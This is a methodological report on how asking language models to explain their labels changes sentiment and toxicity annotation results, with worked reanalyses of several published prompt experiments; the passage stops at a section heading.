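# How asking language models for explanations changes their sentiment and toxicity labels

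## Explanations, labels and ways to measure a shift

In model annotation, a language model assigns category labels to texts, either in place of human annotators or alongside them. A researcher studying how audiences received a film might give a model the sentence "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch" and ask whether it is positive, neutral or negative. A platform might give a model the comment "People who believe this should lose the vote" and ask whether it is toxic. A script repeats the request for thousands or millions of texts and stores the model's one-word answers. The published finding is usually an aggregate, such as the share of reviews labeled negative or a rise in toxic comments after some event.

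Reasonable people could disagree about both of those texts. Social scientists try to settle such cases in advance with a codebook, which defines each category in terms an annotator can apply. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024), half of the toxicity prompts included the definition that human raters had used: a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "likely to make individuals leave a discussion". The comment about losing the vote probably meets this definition. The same study found that ChatGPT labelled about 35 percentage points more film-review sentences neutral when the prompt asked it to explain itself.

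The practice spread quickly after *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 models on 25 benchmarks with instructions but no training examples. The models reached fair agreement with human annotators but did worse than the best classifiers trained for each task. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) repeated 18 of those tasks with current models. The best of these beat GPT-4's 2023 scores on all but two tasks, but they scored below RoBERTa-large, a much older and smaller model trained on labelled examples, on 9 of 17 tasks.

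### Why researchers ask for explanations

One reason to ask a model to explain its labels is auditing. A sentence of justification may show a reviewer that the model misread a joke or missed a quotation, which the label "toxic" alone can't show. Accountability is a related reason, and it matters most for platforms that remove people's posts. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes moderation as work in which people must be able to audit decisions and route them to human review.

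A model's explanation may not show how it chose its label, though. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) shuffled the definitions in a codebook for protest reports so that each one sat under the wrong label. Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the shuffled definitions on about 11% of texts and kept to the original labels on about 56%. A model can evidently produce correct labels without applying the definition it is given, so an explanation that cites the definition doesn't show that the model used it.

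The other motive is accuracy. Prompts that elicit step-by-step reasoning had improved results on reasoning problems, and researchers hoped they would also improve annotation. In *AnnoLLM*, He, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method based on this idea, called explain-then-annotate. They first showed ChatGPT a few correctly labeled examples and asked it to explain why each label was right. They then put the examples and explanations in a longer prompt, which a related OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, used to label new items.

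The method scored 75.6% on judging whether a search keyword suited a query, compared with 71.5% for crowdworkers and 67.8% for a prompt with examples but no explanations. Its gain over that prompt was about three points on a word-meaning task, where humans still scored much higher, and close to zero on yes/no questions about a passage. None of the three tasks involved sentiment or toxicity.

### Label-only, answer-first and reasoning-first prompts

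"Asking for an explanation" can mean asking for it before the label or after it, and these are quite different requests. The sample prompts below are invented, and each would come with the text to label.

| Arrangement | Sample prompt | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | "Is this comment toxic? Answer yes or no and write nothing else." | The label |
| Answer-first explanation | "Is this comment toxic? Write yes or no, then a sentence justifying your answer." | The label, then a justification |
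| Reasoning-first explanation | "Is this comment toxic? Think it through in writing, then finish with yes or no." | Reasoning, then the label |

Strictly speaking, a response is chain of thought only when the model writes its reasoning before the label. The order matters because a typical language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written, and later tokens cannot change earlier ones.

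Write *x* for the text, *I* for the instruction, *y* for the label and *r* for a piece of written reasoning. With a label-only prompt the model draws its label from p(*y* | *I*, *x*), the probability of each label given the instruction and the text. An answer-first prompt has the same form, with a different *I*. The justification comes afterwards and depends on the label, never the other way round. With a reasoning-first prompt the label depends on the reasoning as well:

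p(*y* | *I*, *x*) = Σ p(*r* | *I*, *x*) × p(*y* | *I*, *x*, *r*), summed over every piece of reasoning *r* the model might write.

If an answer-first prompt yields different labels from a label-only prompt, the justification cannot be the cause, because the model writes it after the label. The difference must come from the instruction to explain, which the model reads before writing the label, from sampling randomness, or from both. The instruction could plausibly affect the label, since even meaningless text can change a model's answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings in front of exam questions, and some answers changed.

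Prompts that ask for reasoning first can have larger effects, because the label then follows text that the model wrote itself. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that, in a simulated survey experiment on affordable housing, asking for a rationale before the answer changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the choices, in directions that varied by model.

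Published prompts don't always fit the table. Some of the shortened prompts that Atreja and colleagues used ask for a yes or no and an explanation without fixing which comes first, which leaves the order to the model. In the *AnnoLLM* prompts, ChatGPT's explanations of the examples stated the label first ("The relevance is 'Bad'") and then justified it. A model imitating them would give its label before its reasons, although the method's name puts the explanation first. *AnnoLLM* reports an accuracy of 75.6% with those opening sentences and 74.8% without them, so reasoning before answering didn't improve accuracy on that task.

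Reasoning models cause a different difficulty because they are trained to reason before they answer, whether or not they are prompted to. Given a label-only prompt, such a model may write several hundred tokens of reasoning that the user doesn't see and then return the single word "yes". The label therefore follows reasoning, as it would with a reasoning-first prompt.

Ibrahim and Zaki used the same labelling prompts for all their models, but ran the OpenAI and Gemini models at low reasoning effort and switched reasoning off for Kimi K2.6. Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise used the lowest available setting. A comparison "with and without explanation" therefore means little for a reasoning model unless the study also reports the effort setting.

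There is some evidence that the difference matters. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared choices between gambles under three conditions: no explanation, a one-sentence explanation and a mathematical one. Conversational models' choices changed with the type of explanation requested, while those of four of the seven reasoning models stayed stable. Perhaps those four had already done the reasoning that the prompt would otherwise have added. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices changed in much the same way as the conversational models' did, and two other reasoning models' choices changed under the mathematical condition, so the split between the two types of model is not clean. The results may also not carry over from gambles to labelling film reviews.

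Decision models, a new class of system that Mazzoni and Failla call System One Models, avoid the ambiguity. They take a text and a list of permitted labels, score the labels in a single pass instead of writing token by token, and return a choice with probabilities. They offer a label-only baseline with no room for written reasoning, but they cannot explain their choices. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, the first commercial decision model, Jev, trailed the best language model for each task by a median of 11.6 points on a 100-point accuracy score (macro-F1).

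### Error rates and the share of toxic labels

Reference labels are the human labels that a study treats as correct. Researchers compare a model's labels with them to judge whether a change is an improvement. For toxicity, the base rate is the share of texts that are toxic according to the reference labels. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of those toxic texts that the model labels toxic. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that the model labels toxic.

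Together they fix the number that a researcher would publish:

share labelled toxic = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts mistaken ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same identity in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. Statistical corrections for model-made labels solve this identity for the base rate.

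Suppose that 200 of 1,000 comments are toxic, a base rate of 20%. With a label-only prompt, a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so it flags 160 toxic comments and 80 non-toxic ones, 240 in all, or 24%. If adding a request for an explanation raises both rates by ten percentage points, to 90% and 20%, the model flags 180 toxic comments and 160 non-toxic ones, 340 in all, or 34%. Of the 100 additional flags, 80 are wrong, because there are four times as many non-toxic comments as toxic ones.

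The label-only figure of 24% was already too high. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect model overestimates the share of a class when the base rate is below a threshold and underestimates it when the base rate is above. The threshold equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate (the share of toxic texts that the model fails to flag). In the example, that is 10 / (10 + 20), or one-third. If exactly a third of the comments were toxic, the errors would cancel and the model's total would be correct, even though it mislabelled many comments.

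### Flips, distributions and accuracy

That possibility is a reason to measure three things separately: how many individual labels flip when the prompt changes, how far the label distribution (the share of texts given each label) moves, and how much accuracy changes. Any of them can change a good deal while another stays the same.

A transition table counts how many texts moved from each label to every other label between two prompts. The invented example below covers 100 film-review sentences, with label-only results in the rows and answer-first results in the columns.

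| Label-only ↓ / Answer-first → | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| Neutral | 5 | 9 | 6 | 20 |
| Negative | 5 | 3 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

The 71 sentences on the diagonal kept their label, and the other 29 changed. The totals are the same under both prompts (40 positive, 20 neutral and 40 negative), so a researcher who looked only at them would conclude that the explanation made no difference. The 29 changes could matter a great deal if the researcher then asks which films received the negative sentences.

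The table has no reference labels, so it cannot show how accuracy changed. The change in accuracy is the number of labels corrected minus the number made wrong, divided by the total number of labels. *TIVS* (2026), a paper on models that process images, gives the general formula. For example, accuracy would stay the same if 12 of the 29 flips corrected an error, 12 introduced one, and 5 replaced one wrong label with another. The last kind of flip is possible only with three or more labels.

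Accuracy can also stay the same while the distribution of labels changes. If asking for an explanation leads a model to flag six more toxic comments and six more harmless ones in a set of 100 comments, accuracy is unchanged but the share labelled toxic rises by 12 points.

Cancellation on this scale does occur in practice. In the random-letter experiment, GPT-4.1's average accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions was unchanged to one decimal place. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on the tenth of questions with the largest losses, but gains on other questions made up the difference. Models often sample their answers at random, so some labels will flip when the same prompt runs twice. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much change this noise alone would produce and subtracted it. Annotation studies could do the same, because a transition table for two prompts is hard to interpret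 without a similar table for a single prompt run twice.

The total variation distance summarizes the shift in the label distribution as one number, half the sum of the absolute changes in label shares. If the shares go from 40% positive, 20% neutral and 40% negative to 25%, 45% and 30%, the changes are 15, 25 and 10 points. They add up to 50, so the distance is 25 points, or 0.25. The sum is halved because a text that changes label would otherwise count twice, once for the label it leaves and once for the label it joins. With only two labels, toxic and non-toxic, the distance is the absolute change in the toxic share.

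The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) uses it because it is on the same scale as a proportion, and because the share of any category or group of categories can't differ by more than the distance. It is also the smallest share of texts that must have changed label to produce the new totals. In the example just given, at least 25 of 100 sentences changed label, and possibly many more. In the transition table, the distance is zero even though 29 labels changed.

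This measure doesn't show the direction of a shift, so a study also has to report which labels became more common. It also counts a move from "very positive" to "somewhat positive" the same as a move from "very positive" to "very negative". For scale, *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) measured 0.49 between the labels of a group of models and those of human annotators, on a fine-grained scheme, and 0.45 between the human annotators themselves, averaged over ten ways of splitting them.

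In this report, "label shift" means a change in the distribution of labels a model gives to the same texts when the request for an explanation changes. The term already has another meaning in machine learning. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) uses it for a change in class frequencies between the training data and the data a classifier is later used on, while the distribution of texts within each class stays the same. For example, a spam filter faces this kind of shift if a tenth of mail was spam when it was trained and half of it is spam now. In the toxicity identity, such a shift changes the base rate but not the true positive rate or the false positive rate. In this report, the texts and their reference labels stay fixed, so the base rate cannot change, and any change in the toxic share must come from one or both of the other two rates.

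## A factorial experiment on sentiment and toxicity prompts

The 35-point rise in neutral labels for film reviews comes from an experiment by Atreja and colleagues on how much a researcher's choice of prompt matters. They varied whether the prompt defined the categories, whether it asked for a label or a numerical score, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was long or short. A factorial design, which tests every combination of these four features, gives 16 prompts. Sentiment had only eight because the film-review dataset did not define its labels.

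Three models labelled every text once under each prompt: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo (which the paper calls ChatGPT), Google's PaLM 2, and Falcon-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

| Task | Texts | Possible labels | Prompts | Annotations, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 3,480 | 2 | 16 | 167,040 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2,210 | 5 | 8 | 53,040 |
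| Stance of a reply towards a rumour | 1,675 | 4 | 16 | 80,400 |
| Framing of news headlines about guns | 1,301 | 9 | 16 | 62,448 |
| Total | | | | 362,928 |

The figures below come from the 2024 version of the study, for which the researchers considered only models available by June 2023 and left out GPT-4 because of its price. The published version, *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), adds GPT-4o and still reports that asking for an explanation can change the label distribution a great deal. The 2024 figures are good evidence that such shifts can happen, but they don't reliably indicate how large the shifts would be in a current model.

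### What the prompts asked for

The long toxicity prompt for answers without explanations calls for a yes or no and includes the sentence "Do not provide any other outputs or any explanation for your output." The long version for answers with explanations drops that sentence and is answer-first, with the response "in the first line" and the explanation "in the second line".

The researchers used GPT-3 to paraphrase the long prompts into short ones, then checked that no information was lost. One short prompt reads only "Include an explanation for your response in the output". Of the four explanation prompts for sentiment, three put the answer first and one doesn't specify the order. Of the eight for toxicity, four put the answer first and four don't specify the order.

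GPT-3.5 probably gave its label before its explanation even when it could choose the order. The script that extracted the labels deleted everything after the word "explanation", so a reply that opened with "Explanation:" and ended with the label would have lost its label and counted as unusable. Under 2% of GPT-3.5's replies to the sentiment and toxicity prompts that asked for explanations were unusable. This check is only partial, because it would miss reasoning written without that heading. Still, the experiment mainly tests the instruction to explain, and it provides little evidence about prompts that ask for the reasoning first.

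The experiment's baseline is also unusual because every prompt in the no-explanation group forbids explanations or extra output, whereas a researcher might simply not mention them. The experiment therefore compares asking for an explanation with banning one, and either instruction could be changing the labels.

### Sentiment: GPT-3.5 moves to neutral

The table gives the share of GPT-3.5's usable labels in each category, averaged over the four sentiment prompts on each side, with the human reference labels for comparison.

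| Label | No explanation | Explanation | Change (points) | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 5.05% | 1.43% | −3.62 | 18.1% |
| Somewhat positive | 33.25% | 16.74% | −16.51 | 23.1% |
| Neutral | 19.68% | 54.37% | +34.69 | 17.6% |
| Somewhat negative | 26.12% | 19.57% | −6.55 | 28.6% |
| Very negative | 15.90% | 7.89% | −8.01 | 12.6% |

The paper describes this as GPT-3.5 labelling "34% more" content neutral, but the increase is 34 percentage points, and the neutral share nearly tripled.

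Only the neutral label gained, so the total variation distance between the label distributions with and without an explanation equals its gain of 34.69 points. The distance from the reference labels was about 16 points without an explanation, mostly because GPT-3.5 rarely used "very positive", and about 37 points with one.

Accuracy fell from 46.11% to 36.21%. Some drop was almost unavoidable given the new distribution of labels. Human raters called 389 of the 2,210 reviews (17.6%) neutral. Even if GPT-3.5 had labeled all 389 neutral, at least two-thirds of its neutral labels would have been wrong.

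The shift to neutral also reduced positive labels more than negative ones. The combined share of the two positive labels fell from 38.3% to 18.2%, while the negative share fell from 42.0% to 27.5%. The human labels are almost evenly balanced, at 41.1% positive and 41.3% negative. For the same films, a researcher would have reported a slight lean towards negative reviews using the no-explanation prompts, but about three negative reviews for every two positive ones using the explanation prompts.

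The other two models became more accurate on the same reviews, so asking for an explanation doesn't always make sentiment labels less accurate. The next table shows accuracy in percent for all four tasks, first without an explanation and then with one.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 46.1 → 36.2 | 50.3 → 55.7 | 23.0 → 34.1 |
| Toxicity | 71.3 → 71.2 | 82.7 → 81.1 | 32.3 → 23.2 |
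| Rumour stance | 59.6 → 63.7 | 62.6 → 60.0 | 7.4 → 7.3 |
| News frames | 67.0 → 54.9 | 56.3 → 68.0 | 31.2 → 41.9 |

Results improved by more than two points in five of the twelve comparisons, worsened by more than two in four, and barely changed in three. No model improved on every task, and each task had at least one model that didn't improve. PaLM 2's result on news frames deserves little weight because the model refused so often that only about a fifth of its replies were usable.

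Even with an explanation, Falcon did only moderately better on sentiment than a program that labels every review "somewhat negative", which would score 28.6%. Without an explanation, Falcon did worse than that program.

One fairly consistent benefit of asking for an explanation was more usable replies. Falcon's usable share rose from 34% to 55% on rumour stance, and PaLM 2's rose from 78% to 92% on sentiment. PaLM 2 sometimes gave an invalid label, such as "negative" when the permitted labels were "very negative" and "somewhat negative". Atreja and colleagues suggest that models return fewer invalid or missing labels when they also have to explain their answers.

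The published accuracy figures leave out unusable replies, but the gains for PaLM 2 and Falcon don't depend on leaving them out. If every unusable reply counts as an error, PaLM 2's accuracy on sentiment rises from about 39% to 51%, and Falcon's from about 14% to 22%. In relative terms, both gains are larger than the published ones.

A later sentiment study found a shift in the opposite direction from GPT-3.5's, so the GPT-3.5 results don't reliably predict even the direction of the shift for another model or prompt.

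### Toxicity: Falcon flags nearly everything

Crowdworkers had judged 595 of the 3,480 comments (17.1%) toxic. Falcon labeled 78.42% of them toxic without an explanation and 91.59% with one, and its accuracy fell from 32.25% to 23.23%. Labeling every comment non-toxic would have been 82.9% accurate.

The paper doesn't report Falcon's true and false positive rates, but the published numbers determine them. Write *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true positive rate and *f* for the false positive rate. The share labelled toxic is the identity from the previous section:

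share = *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Accuracy counts the toxic comments that the model flagged and the non-toxic comments that it left alone:

accuracy = *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*)

Adding the two equations removes *f*, because *f* and 1 − *f* sum to one:

share + accuracy = 2 × *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*)

and therefore

*t* = (share + accuracy − (1 − *b*)) / (2 × *b*)

Without an explanation, share and accuracy add up to 1.107. Subtracting 0.829 leaves 0.278, and dividing that by 0.342 gives a true positive rate of about 81%. Substituting this into the first equation gives a false positive rate of about 78%. With an explanation, the sum is 1.148, which gives a true positive rate of about 93% and a false positive rate of about 91%.

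| Falcon-7B, toxicity | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic (published) | 78.4% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy (published) | 32.3% | 23.2% |
| True positive rate (derived) | about 81% | about 93% |
| False positive rate (derived) | about 78% | about 91% |
| Flagged comments that were toxic (derived) | about 17.7% | about 17.4% |

The derived rates are this report's own calculation, which assumes the base rate is still 17.1% among usable outputs. However, about 12% of Falcon's replies were unusable, and the paper doesn't report how many of those were for toxic comments.

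There are two reasons to trust the derived rates anyway. First, they imply a macro-F1 of 0.32 without an explanation and 0.23 with one, which exactly match the values the paper reports. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the labels equally. Second, the result would hold even if the assumption were fairly far off. If toxic comments had dropped out more than twice as often as the rest and made up only 15% of the usable replies, Falcon's true positive rate would exceed its false positive rate by eight or nine points, which is still very poor.

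Falcon barely told toxic comments from non-toxic ones under either prompt. Of all the comments, 17.1% were toxic, and the share among those Falcon flagged was less than a percentage point higher. In a full set of 3,480 comments, asking for explanations would have added about 458 flags, 386 of them wrong. As Atreja and colleagues warn, a platform relying on Falcon could remove more content if it asked for explanations, but it would remove most of its harmless comments with either prompt. The experiment measured a change in how often a nearly uninformative classifier labels comments toxic, which may not tell us much about models that can do the task.

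### Toxicity: accuracy holds for the larger models

GPT-3.5's accuracy on toxicity was 71.34% without an explanation and 71.22% with one. But with 71% accuracy and a dataset in which 17.1% of comments are toxic, a model could label anywhere from about 12% to about 46% of all comments toxic, depending on whether its errors are mostly misses or false alarms.

Macro-F1 considerably narrows the possible share of comments labeled toxic, because false positives and false negatives affect it differently. GPT-3.5 scored 0.65 both with and without a request for an explanation. Given that score and the reported accuracy, it must have labeled roughly 39% to 42% of comments toxic in each condition. The request therefore changed the share by about three points at most, again assuming that the base rate held. In both conditions, GPT-3.5 flagged more than twice as many comments as the human raters did.

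This contrasts with its sentiment labels, which moved by 35 points under the same kind of instruction. But the paper has no transition tables, so it does not show whether individual labels flipped, or whether the share rose under some prompts and fell under others.

For PaLM 2, the same calculation puts the toxic share at about a quarter under both conditions, but the input is less certain. The paper reports PaLM 2's toxicity accuracy as 82.70% without an explanation and 81.13% with one, and it reports the same two figures for prompts without and with a definition. The macro-F1 scores match as well. This may be a coincidence, or it may be a copying error that makes one of the two comparisons wrong.

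Not all later small models show the increase seen in Falcon. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three open models of about Falcon's size on 500 tweets, 43.0% of them hate speech according to the reference labels. Compared with a plain prompt, a prompt that allowed brief reasoning before the label raised the share labelled hate speech from 43.0% to 47.0% for Zephyr, but lowered it from 75.2% to 65.0% for Mistral and from 70.6% to 68.0% for Qwen.

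With the plain prompt, Zephyr labelled exactly the same share of tweets hateful as the reference labels did, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. With reasoning, it missed only 20.2% of the hateful tweets, and the share it labelled hateful rose above the reference to 47.0%. That share implies a false positive rate of about 22%, so both kinds of error became rarer, and accuracy rose from about 73% to about 79%.

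### Other explanations for the shifts

Longer replies give an automatic label extractor more chances to make a mistake, so the shift in sentiment could in principle be a parsing artefact. Atreja and colleagues used a script that searched each reply for the permitted labels and accepted the reply only if it found exactly one. "Neutral" is the only single-word sentiment label. If GPT-3.5 had answered "positive", which was not on the list, and then said that part of the review had a neutral tone, the script would have recorded "neutral".

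An error of this kind seems unlikely to account for the whole shift, because it would have to affect about a third of the replies. GPT-3.5 returned a permitted label every time when the prompts asked for a label and banned explanations, and there is no clear reason why it would return labels outside the permitted list so often when it also had to explain. Ruling out this possibility would require the raw replies.

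Dropping unusable replies can't explain the sentiment result either. The share of usable replies fell only from 99.95% to 98.17%, and even if none of the unusable replies had been neutral, the neutral share of all replies would still be 53.4%. The case is less certain for Falcon on toxicity, where about one reply in eight was unusable both with and without explanations. The 13-point rise would disappear if nearly all the unusable replies without explanations should have counted as toxic and nearly all those with explanations as non-toxic, which is arithmetically possible but not very plausible.

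Chance is easier to dismiss as an explanation for the shift in the neutral share. Each side of the sentiment comparison contains 8,840 replies, and with that many, random variation would move the share by about one percentage point. The study labelled each text only once per prompt, so it doesn't show how many individual labels would change on a second run.

The wording of the prompts is a more serious problem. The long toxicity prompt that requests an explanation includes the instruction "Only respond with a yes or a no" and then asks for an explanation. The long prompt for sentiment labels has the same contradiction. The short prompts mostly avoid it, so comparing long and short prompts would show whether the contradiction matters, but the paper doesn't break down the effect of explanations by prompt length. If the contradiction alone caused the rise in GPT-3.5's neutral share, that share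 would have had to rise by about 69 points under the long prompts and not at all under the short ones. PaLM 2 and Falcon received the same contradictory prompts and became more accurate on average.

The short prompts are also flawed because GPT-3 paraphrased each one separately, so some pairs differ in more than the request for an explanation. In one short toxicity pair, the model must give "the probability of toxicity" when no explanation is requested and the text's "toxicity level" when one is. A mildly rude comment could reasonably get a high number on the first scale and a low one on the second.

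### The pooling of labels and scores

The hardest objection to answer is that the published effect of explanations pools two prompt formats that gave quite different results. Half of the prompts asked for a label, and the other half asked for a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers then compared with the human labels. GPT-3.5's accuracy on sentiment was 46.39% with label prompts and 35.91% with score prompts.

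Most of Falcon's 13-point increase in toxic labels must have come from the score prompts. In the tables, its accuracy on toxicity with label prompts was 17.68%, and calling every comment toxic would give 17.1%. Falcon was evidently calling nearly every comment toxic when it had to answer yes or no, with or without an explanation, which left little room for a rise. Because the 13 points is an average over both kinds of prompt, the toxic share with score prompts must have risen by more than that. Those scores become labels through a cutoff, so if many of Falcon's scores lay just below it, a small upward drift would change many labels to toxic.

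For GPT-3.5 on sentiment, the published averages are consistent with a much wider range of accuracy figures. The table shows two sets of figures, in percent, that would both produce these averages.

| Possible case | Label prompts, no explanation → explanation | Score prompts, no explanation → explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the score prompts are affected | 46.4 → 46.4 | 45.8 → 25.6 |
| Both formats are equally affected | 51.4 → 41.4 | 40.8 → 30.8 |

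In the first case, asking GPT-3.5 for a label and an explanation would not have changed its accuracy, and the whole effect would come from prompts that ask for five probabilities and an explanation. Most researchers who want sentiment labels don't write prompts like that. The reverse case, in which only the label prompts were affected, is much harder to reconcile with the label shares. Neutral would have to account for at least 69% of the labels given with an explanation, and accuracy under those prompts would be 36.5%. Human raters called only 17.6% of the reviews neutral, so nearly two-thirds of the remaining labels would have to be correct, on a five-way task that GPT-3.5 otherwise got right less than half the time.

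So the score prompts almost certainly contributed to the 35 points, but it is unclear whether the label prompts did. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed one feature at a time and that the features may interact. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* provides evidence of such interactions in another task. In its five factorial experiments, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged similarity, and asking for a justification changed the size of other biases, such as those caused by the order and labels of the response options. Averaging over the other settings can hide these interactions.

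The paper gives full label distributions for only two of the twelve combinations of model and task, GPT-3.5 on sentiment and Falcon on toxicity, both selected to illustrate a fall in accuracy. GPT-3.5 lost even more accuracy on news frames, about 12 points, but the paper doesn't include that distribution. The shifts of 35 and 13 points therefore show what asking for an explanation can do, but the typical shift across the experiment could be much smaller. GPT-3.5's share of toxic labels, for example, moved by at most three points.

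## Sentiment experiments that change the order of label and explanation

GPT-3.5's labels for film reviews shifted towards neutral when it had to explain them. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, tested newer OpenAI models on financial news and found that the labels from one of them, GPT-4.1, shifted away from neutral instead. They also compared prompts that put the explanation before the label with a prompt that puts it after, which gives some evidence of how much a shift depends on reasoning the model has already written.

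### Four prompts for financial news

The texts came from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of 4,845 sentences from English-language financial news. Between five and eight people with knowledge of finance labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative, according to how they expected it to affect the company's share price in the short term. The majority label, which serves as the reference, is neutral for 59.3% of the sentences, positive for 28.2% and negative for 12.5%.

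GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are conversational models, and o3-mini is a reasoning model. Each labelled the sentences under four prompts.

| Arrangement | Name in the paper | Main instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | No-CoT | Give the answer and nothing else |
| Answer-first | LIRA | Answer, then explain in one or two sentences |
| Short reasoning-first | CoT-Short | Think step by step for a short time, then answer |
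| Long reasoning-first | CoT-Long | Think step by step for a long time, then answer |

Other researchers call the two orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict, the terms used in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

All four prompts asked whether a headline was good or bad for the share price. The permitted answers were "YES" for good, "NO" for bad and "UNKNOWN" if uncertain, which counted as neutral.

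### GPT-4.1 moves away from neutral

The paper includes confusion matrices, which show how often each model label occurs with each human label. The column totals give the label distribution, and the cells where the model and humans agree add up to the accuracy. All figures below are percentages of the 4,845 sentences.

| Model and prompt | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
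| GPT-4o, label-only | 34.6 | 48.8 | 16.5 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning-first | 35.8 | 47.3 | 16.9 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1, label-only | 38.7 | 45.7 | 15.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1, short reasoning-first | 47.4 | 33.0 | 19.7 | 67.2 |
| o3-mini, label-only | 52.5 | 30.6 | 17.0 | 67.4 |
| o3-mini, short reasoning-first | 53.2 | 28.8 | 18.0 | 65.6 |
| Human labels | 28.2 | 59.3 | 12.5 | |

The share of sentences that GPT-4.1 labeled neutral fell by 12.7 points, so the model changed its label for at least one sentence in eight. The shares for GPT-4o and o3-mini moved by less than two points. Label changes that cancelled out wouldn't show in these matrices, because they compare each prompt's labels with the human labels and not with the other prompt's labels.

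How much GPT-4.1's shift matters depends on which statistic a researcher publishes. The model labeled about 2.5 sentences positive for every negative one without reasoning and 2.4 with it, close to the human ratio of 2.3. But the share of news it labeled as likely to move a stock price, in either direction, rose from 54% with the label-only prompt to 67% with the reasoning prompt. In the human labels, it was 41%.

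Most of the added errors were neutral sentences that GPT-4.1 called positive. It mislabeled about 24% of neutral sentences this way with the label-only prompt and 36% with short reasoning. Vamvourellis and Mehta give the label-only rate as about 14%, but the 14.4% in the matrix is a share of all sentences. The share of neutral sentences that GPT-4.1 called negative also rose, from 7% to 13%. By comparison, o3-mini called 43% of neutral sentences positive without being asked to reason and 44% when asked.

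With reasoning, GPT-4.1 recognised about 90% of the truly positive sentences, up from 85%. But that gain amounts to 1.4% of the dataset, while correct neutral labels fell by 10.6%.

Models also mislabel neutral texts in other languages, even when the request for reasoning does not change. In a Turkish sentiment test, *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, labelled 70.1% of neutral texts positive. GPT-4.1's reasoning seems to have worsened a common kind of error rather than created a new one. Vamvourellis and Mehta point out that GPT-4.1 behaves more like o3-mini when it reasons, and suggest that its training may have included reasoning written by such models, but they did not test this.

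### Losses that appear before any reasoning

Vamvourellis and Mehta score the prompts by macro-F1. For a single label, F1 is

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the label / (times the model gave it + times the humans gave it)

With the label-only prompt, GPT-4.1 labeled 38.7% of all sentences positive, and the humans labeled 28.2% positive. Both gave the positive label to the same 24.1% of sentences, so the F1 for "positive" is 2 × 24.1 / (38.7 + 28.2), or 0.72. Macro-F1 weights the three labels equally, so the rare negative label counts as much as the common neutral one.

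The annotators agreed unanimously on 2,262 of the sentences. The macro-F1 scores on those sentences are the most useful for comparing the prompts because their reference labels are least in doubt.

| Model | Label-only | Answer-first | Short reasoning-first | Long reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.841 | 0.866 |
| o3-mini | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.784 |

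GPT-4.1 scored 0.114 lower with the short reasoning prompt than with the label-only prompt. About half of that drop, 0.060, already appeared with the answer-first prompt, where the explanation can't have caused it because it came after the label. Being told to explain seems to have made GPT-4.1's labels worse, and writing the reasoning first seems to have made them worse still. GPT-4o's smaller drop splits in much the same way.

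The answer-first prompt accounts for half of the loss only on sentences where all annotators agreed. On sentences where only 50–65% agreed, it accounts for under a third of GPT-4.1's loss. On those with 75–99% agreement, GPT-4o scored lower with the answer-first prompt (0.689) than with either reasoning prompt (0.706 and 0.718).

The appendix matrices should supply the label shares for the answer-first prompt, but they conflict with the main results. GPT-4.1's matrix for long reasoning is identical to its label-only matrix. Its answer-first matrix implies a macro-F1 slightly above the label-only score, although GPT-4.1 did worse answer-first at every level of agreement. The paper's discussion reports that neutral sentences labelled positive made up roughly 19–22% of GPT-4.1's output under the prompts that ask for reasoning or an explanation, and 14% under the label-only prompt. If these figures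 are right, most of the increase in this error was present even when the label came first.

### Differences in wording

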